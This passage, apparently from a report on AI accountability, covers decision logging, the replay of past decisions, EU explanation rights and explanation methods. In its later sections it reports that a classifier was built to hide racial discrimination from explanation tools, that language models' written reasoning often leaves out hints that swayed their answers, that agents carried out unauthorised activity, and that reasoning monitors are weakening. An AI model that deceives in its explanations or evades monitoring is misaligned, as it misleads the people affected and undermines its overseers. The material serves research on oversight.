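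Hashes can't show that an entry was true when someone made it, or that the software logged everything it should have. Keeping records in separate places helps with both problems. Uber supplied most of the data about the Tempe crash, but the Volvo's own control modules independently recorded some of the same speeds and movements, and the NTSB found that the two sets of data agreed. The streaming records came from companies with no stake in the outcome.

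### Running a past decision again

Another test is to feed the stored inputs back into the same version of the system and see whether it gives the same output. The agency could try this every month with 50 past claims. If some can't be rerun because a setting or document is missing, the agency finds out before an appeal depends on the missing record.

Replaying stored data can also show whether a later version of the software would have done better. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through software from September 2018. Uber reported that the new version would have recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber had an obvious interest in that result, and outsiders could check it only if they had both the stored data and the software.

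Language models are harder to replay because they usually choose among likely next words partly at random. Suppose a model would recommend refusing a particular claim 70% of the time and approving it 30% of the time. If it originally recommended refusal, a single replay would have a 30% chance of contradicting an accurate record. Repeating the replay many times would show that the refusal had depended partly on chance. Turning the randomness off helps, but small differences in how a supplier's computers carry out the calculations can still change the output.

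Suppliers also update and withdraw models. Unless a company's contract guarantees access to the old version, replay may become impossible before the deadline for appeals. A company can avoid this by keeping its own copy of a downloadable model, along with the surrounding software and any database the model searched. An agent is harder to replay because its later steps depend on the replies it received. Investigators would have to feed it the recorded replies in an isolated copy of the system, or it might repeat real actions, such as making a payment. The original record therefore has to be good enough to use without a replay.

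### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems that log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification: when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified it. The article doesn't expressly require a benefits system to record what the reviewer saw or how long they had the file open.

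Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26 requires deployers, to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. These rules will take effect on the same dates as the oversight duties. Six months can be too short, since the Cigna patient who appealed waited seven months for an outside reviewer's finding. An agency should keep the record at least until the last possible appeal is over.

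Rules for automated vehicles are more specific about recording who is in control, but they cover less of how a decision was made. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane-keeping systems, requires a log of when the system starts and stops driving, when it asks the driver to take over and when it begins an emergency manoeuvre. German law requires data about switches between driver and system to be deleted after six months, or after three years if there was an accident. A log of this kind would have shown who was driving in the Tempe crash, but not that the software took a pedestrian for a vehicle or where the operator was looking.

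In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the expert group's draft *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) stated that responsibility cannot pass to machines. It would have required states to have effective internal means of investigating and reporting incidents that may have broken the laws of war. A later draft also called for traceability, according to an ICRC working paper (2026). The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The group's chair said the report included measures on responsibility and accountability, while Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and that important paragraphs were gone, according to a transcript of preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. In November governments agreed to spend two years developing rules but left open whether these would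 be binding, The Science Diplomat reported.

The 2025 draft didn't specify what a weapon must record, and an "internal" investigation leaves the evidence with the armed force whose attack is in question. Networked weapons make an attack harder to reconstruct. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that the sensor that finds a target and the computer that validates it may change with the circumstances. Investigators would need matching logs from every component that took part. Even perfect logs couldn't provide the meaningful control that accountability depends on, as Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues.

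### Privacy, secrecy and cost

A complete record of the housing claim includes a hospital letter, which the agency must protect and shouldn't keep for longer than it needs. People may also have a right to have their data erased, which seems to conflict with append-only storage. The agency can store the letter separately and put only its hash, computed with a secret random value, in the permanent log. It can then delete the letter without breaking the chain, though nobody will be able to fully reconstruct the decision.

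Recording what overseers do also means monitoring employees at work. A camera was justified in the Uber car because a few seconds of inattention could kill someone. For a benefits reviewer, logging which pages were open and for how long gives investigators most of what they need without filming anyone's face. The agency and its staff should agree on when managers may look at one person's log, such as after a complaint, and managers should use group figures otherwise.

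Companies and armed forces may refuse to disclose how their systems work. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said before the experts adopted their report that nothing in it should be read as requiring states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. Even when the public cannot see such material, a court or safety investigator can often examine it in confidence.

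Storage costs vary widely. If each of the agency's 10,000 daily claims needs 5 megabytes, a year's records take up about 18 terabytes. At 2 cents per gigabyte per month, keeping them for another year would cost about 4,400 euros. But if each car's sensors produced a gigabyte every second, 40 cars driving eight hours a day would produce more than 1,100 terabytes daily. Operators of such cars might save full data only around crashes and sudden braking. They should also keep a random sample of ordinary driving, because otherwise they can't tell whether a fault found after a crash is common.

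### Auditing one case and auditing many

An audit of a single decision traces one outcome back to its causes. In the housing case, it would show that the summary had left out the letter, but not how many other claimants the same problem had affected.

An audit that looks for patterns starts with the records of all decisions. Suppose the agency searches a month's 60,000 refusals for files with a hospital letter that the reviewer never opened, and finds 900. Staff recheck 100 of these at random and find that 40 refusals were wrong. About 360 of the 900 are probably wrong, with a plausible range of 270 to 450. If only 5% of those 360 claimants appealed, the appeals office would have seen about 18 of the wrong refusals. The search works only if the agency keeps a record of every decision, including those nobody challenged, with the same fields in each record.

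Uber had material for a similar audit. Its test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. Any one of these 25 might look like the other driver's fault, but together they are a reason to check whether Uber's cars braked in ways that other drivers didn't expect. They aren't proof, since cars that stop often in city traffic will sometimes be hit from behind anyway. Uber's cars had also driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. If Uber had kept the logs, it could have searched them for objects whose classification kept changing.

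Access to records should depend on the task. Claimants need the record of their own case, while the auditor can usually work from everyone's records with the names removed. But to check whether the system treats disabled people worse, for example, the auditor needs to know which records belong to disabled people, so removing every sensitive detail would hide any unequal treatment. The supplier needs examples of errors, without personal data.

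Regulators need access to records before anything goes wrong. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, Arizona's authorities had collected no information from self-driving companies to monitor how safely they operated. After the crash, the NTSB included one representative each from Uber and Volvo in the group that examined the car's automation. These representatives knew the systems best, but their employers had the most to lose from the findings. An agency in the NTSB's position therefore needs staff who can read the raw data without the companies' help.

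## How far can an AI decision be explained afterwards?

Suppose a bank's software gives a loan applicant 580 points, the pass mark is 620, and a clerk confirms the refusal. A good decision record includes all of this, but the applicant still wants to know why she was refused. She could be asking why the bank let software assess her, why the software gave her 580 points, or why the clerk accepted the result.

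Only the question about the 580 points concerns the model. The bank's managers can explain why they let software assess loans, and their reasons should be in the delegation rule and the tests behind it. The clerk can explain why she agreed, if she had a reason. A bank can give both explanations even if nobody understands its model, and tracing responsibility depends mostly on them. It can also fail to give them even if the model is simple. Cigna's list of approved tests was easy to understand, but understanding it didn't explain why doctors signed refusals without opening the files.

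The useful answer also depends on who is asking. Here is what three people might need, supposing that the commander's autonomous weapon has just struck a tractor:

| | Why was the system allowed to decide? | Why this output? | Why did a person accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | Whether the bank may use software for this, and who answers for it | Which of her data counted, and what would have changed the result | Whether anyone read her file |
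| Auditor | The test results that managers saw when they approved it | Whether the same factors drive thousands of results, and for which groups | Review times and catch rates |
| Commander | Which targets and surroundings the tests covered | What the sensor took the tractor for, and when it would do so again | What the officer who activated the weapon knew about the area |

Auditors and applicants need different explanations of an AI decision. An auditor needs more than one applicant's letter to detect discrimination, but a chart of 10,000 other people is of little use to that applicant. A commander may have to ground a weapon before anyone knows what went wrong.

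### Splitting a score into contributions

Suppose the bank's model is a simple sum, with income in thousands of euros a year:

score = 600 + 2 × income − 40 × missed payments

The applicant earns 30,000 euros and has missed two payments, so she scores 600 + 60 − 80 = 580. The average applicant earns 40,000 euros, has missed 0.5 payments and scores 660. A contribution score divides the gap of 80 points between the factors:

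| Factor | Difference from average | Points per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −10 | 2 | −20 |
| Missed payments | +1.5 | −40 | −60 |
| Total | | | −80 |

Missed payments account for three quarters of the gap. The split is exact because the model adds up the two factors separately, but it depends on whom the applicant is compared with. Suppose successful applicants on average earn 60,000 euros, have missed 0.5 payments and score 700. Compared with that average, she loses 60 points for income and 60 for missed payments. The bank could truthfully tell her that missed payments were the main reason for the gap or that they accounted for half of it, so an explanation of this kind should include the comparison used.

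### What would have changed the result?

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. The applicant would have reached 620 points if she had missed one payment instead of two, or if she had earned 50,000 euros. She doesn't need to know the formula to use the explanation. If one of the missed payments is a mistake in the credit agency's files, she knows that correcting it would get her the loan.

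But a refusal usually has several counterfactuals, and the bank chooses which to mention. If it told the applicant only about her income, she would have no reason to check her payment record. Some counterfactuals also require impossible changes, such as undoing a payment she really missed. And a counterfactual describes the model at the time of the decision, so if she spends a year improving her record, the bank may have changed the model by the time she reapplies.

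Neither method shows whether 40 points is a fair penalty for a missed payment. The people who approved the model have to justify that.

### Why the split is less certain for complex models

In complex models, one factor's effect can depend on another, so the effects don't simply add up. Suppose the bank deducts another 60 points from anyone who earns less than 35,000 euros and has missed at least two payments. The applicant now scores 520, which is 140 points below average. It is unclear how many of those 140 points are due to her income, because the extra deduction depends on both her income and her missed payments.

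How much each factor contributed to the score depends on the order of the calculation. If we start with the average applicant and lower the income first, the score falls by 20 points, and adding the missed payments then lowers it by another 120. If we add the missed payments first, the score falls by 60 points, and lowering the income then takes off another 80. A popular method based on Shapley values, an idea from game theory, averages all the possible orders, so it would assign 50 points to income and 90 to missed payments. This is a reasonable convention for dividing a joint effect, but the model itself does not contain these numbers.

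With 30 factors, the number of possible orders has 33 digits, so software usually has to estimate the average. It also has to fill in values for the factors it leaves out, and may test the model on people who couldn't exist, such as a 19-year-old with 20 years' work experience. Another common method, LIME, fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour on cases close to the applicant's. In 2022 Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared several methods and found that they often disagreed about which factors mattered most. The data scientists they interviewed had no agreed way to settle these disagreements.

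A company can also design a model so that these methods give misleading explanations. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built a classifier that was designed to discriminate by race while its explanations pointed to harmless factors. LIME and similar methods test a model on artificial variations of a case, and the classifier discriminated only on real cases. An auditor should therefore not rely on explanations alone, but also compare the model's results for real applicants from different groups.

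Counterfactuals work better for complex models, because the bank can change an input and run the model again. Even with the extra penalty, the applicant would have passed with one missed payment or an income of 50,000 euros.

### Should important decisions use only simple models?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should stop trying to explain complex models in high-stakes decisions and instead use models that people can understand directly. An explanation of a complex model is in effect a second, simpler model. If the simpler model always matched the one a bank uses to assess loan applicants, the bank could use the simpler one instead. If the two match for only 90% of applicants, the other 10% get a false explanation of their decision.

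Rudin also disputes that simple models are less accurate than complex ones. She finds that they usually do about as well on data that fits in a table of meaningful columns, such as credit histories or criminal records. For example, one model uses three rules based on age, sex and previous offences to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts whose formula is secret.

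That argument is weaker for other kinds of data. Nobody has a three-rule list that can be used to interpret an X-ray or a 31-page benefits file as well as a large model does. Rudin and others have built image models that show similar known examples as the reason for a classification, but these still rely on a complex model to measure similarity.

Lenders also worry that applicants would exploit a formula they could read. Rudin answers that a well-designed formula would reward applicants for doing what the lender wants, such as paying bills on time. This argument holds for payment history but not for fraud detection, where criminals could use the rules to avoid getting caught.

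The philosopher Alex John London objects more generally that careful testing can justify a medical decision better than a plausible account of the mechanism, which may turn out to be wrong. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because experience showed that it was effective.

Rudin has the better case for the loan, because the data fits in a table and the applicant needs to be able to dispute the decision. A bank that prefers a complex model should at least measure how many more loans that model gets right than a simple one would.

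### Does a language model's reasoning explain its answer?

A language model can read the whole loan file and, unlike other complex models, write out its reasoning (known as a chain of thought) before it recommends a refusal. But the model also generates this text, and the calculations that produce the answer don't all pass through it. The answer may in effect be fixed early, and the model may then generate reasons that fit it. A convincing explanation may therefore be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect what produced the output.

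In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether AI models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at a particular answer, such as a suggestion from the user. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, so its reasoning ought to have mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was on average longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so greater length is not a sign of a more complete explanation.

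Those models are now old. Young ran a similar test on 12 models that anyone can download, most of them newer, and found that they acknowledged the hint at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's training method predicted its rate better than its size did. A keyword search found that models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in about 87.5% of cases, but in their final answers in only about 28.6%. The rates also depend on how researchers count an acknowledgement, and three ways of classifying the same responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

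The gap between reasoning and answer matters because a company that uses a model may never see its full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of what suppliers offer, found in May that OpenAI provided only summaries of its models' reasoning and that some of Anthropic's models left the reasoning out by default.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the hint tests, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because every explanation leaves something out and an incomplete one isn't necessarily false. That is a fair objection to calling the other 75% of Claude's reasoning dishonest, but it doesn't help the loan applicant much. If her postcode changed the decision and the bank's letter discusses only her income, every sentence in the letter could be true and she still couldn't challenge the use of her postcode.

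### How long will visible reasoning be useful?

A model's written reasoning can warn an overseer even when it doesn't fully explain a decision. If an agent writes that it is about to delete files nobody asked it to delete, an overseer can stop it without knowing everything that led to the plan. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes monitoring a model's reasoning as potentially far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. OpenAI has also said that such monitoring, had it been running, would probably have caught its agents' unauthorised activity in a hacking incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face.

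Research from late 2026 suggests that AI models are becoming harder to monitor through their written reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) collects what the leading developers had disclosed about this. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra through its reasoning, and a large increase in what the model can do without writing its reasoning down. Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its reasoning was still readable and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

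The trend will probably continue. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable, although their study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, relied on indirect measures. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

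Outsiders have trouble checking any of this. Davies and Bearman propose that developers report five things, including whether the reasoning is readable, whether it is faithful and how much it helps a monitor. They found that none of the three companies reports all five, though at least one company has reported each item. They also want qualified outsiders to have access to the raw reasoning and to relevant details of a model's design. Developers have some reason to refuse, since competitors could use the raw reasoning to train their own models.

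A benefits agency can't wait for that, but its reviewers can still check any evidence that the reasoning cites. This shows whether there is a good reason for the refusal, but not whether that evidence led the model to recommend it.

### What the law says a company must explain

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting" and sent her a score suggesting very good credit. An Austrian court ruled that this explanation was not enough, but the city authorities responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had already done its duty.

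The dispute led to a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The court held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of automated decisions that significantly affect them. A company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard, because most people couldn't follow them. But a company must still explain its system even if the system is complex.

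The court suggested that a counterfactual might be enough in a case like this one. The bank could then tell the loan applicant which data it used and that she would have got the loan with one fewer missed payment. The requirement to explain what was "actually applied" is harder to meet with a language model. If the bank sent her the model's own account of the refusal, it would have to show that the account described what happened, and the hint tests give a judge reason to doubt that it did.

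Companies can't refuse an explanation just by calling their method a trade secret. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case. The ruling therefore rejected an Austrian law that generally denied people access to information if disclosing it would endanger a trade secret. A court that sees the formula can also check whether a simple counterfactual is true, which the phone customer couldn't have done.

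The GDPR right covers decisions that a computer makes alone or with human involvement that is only a formality. The AI Act adds a right for cases in which a person really decides with a system's help. *Article 86*, on the AI Act Service Desk, lets people ask the organisation that used a high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, and EU or national law may make exceptions.

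Article 86 therefore covers more than the model. To explain the system's role in the loan refusal, the bank would have to describe what the clerk did with the score. If she confirmed it after four seconds, disclosing that would help the applicant argue that the software had made the decision.

It is unclear whether anyone can yet use the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, the Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the postponed parts. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify credit scoring and similar uses as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027.

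The consumer organisation BEUC wants official guidelines on Article 86. Its *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the Dun & Bradstreet ruling should shape how authorities interpret the new right, and that an explanation should contain enough for someone to recognise a breach of the law and complain about it. BEUC also wants organisations to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse to explain. Automatic explanations would help people who don't know they have the right, but they could also encourage standard letters that don't explain the individual decision, so the guidelines would have to set a standard for content as well.

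### When no faithful explanation exists

When a designer can't find out why a system produces its outputs, one option is to let it make fewer decisions alone. A benefits agency could let a language model find the relevant pages and approve straightforward claims, while a person decides every claim that might be refused from the file and writes the reasons. Claimants rarely ask why a claim was approved. The agency gives up much of the speed it wanted, since refusals are often the claims that take longest. The method also fails if reviewers see the model's recommendation first and write reasons to match it, because their explanations may then be no more faithful than the model's.

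The agency could instead use a simpler model for the decision itself. A language model might extract facts from the file, such as whether a form arrived and whether the claimant was in hospital, and a published rule would then determine the result. A claimant could dispute each fact separately. Young describes a similar research method, in which the model translates a question into a short program and running the program produces the answer. The program therefore shows how the answer was calculated, but the method doesn't work for open-ended questions. A fixed rule will also mishandle circumstances its drafters didn't foresee. And the agency could show that the language model had misread a letter, but still couldn't explain why.

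The remaining option is to justify the system by its tested performance, as London proposes for medicine. This suits a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, or software that marks suspicious spots on a scan for a doctor to examine, because the people these systems protect need them to be right much more than they need reasons. However, test results are evidence only for conditions like those in the tests, and they don't explain individual decisions. If tests show that 2% of an agency's refusals are wrong, a refused claimant learns that her refusal is probably correct, but not what she would have to prove to show that it was wrong.
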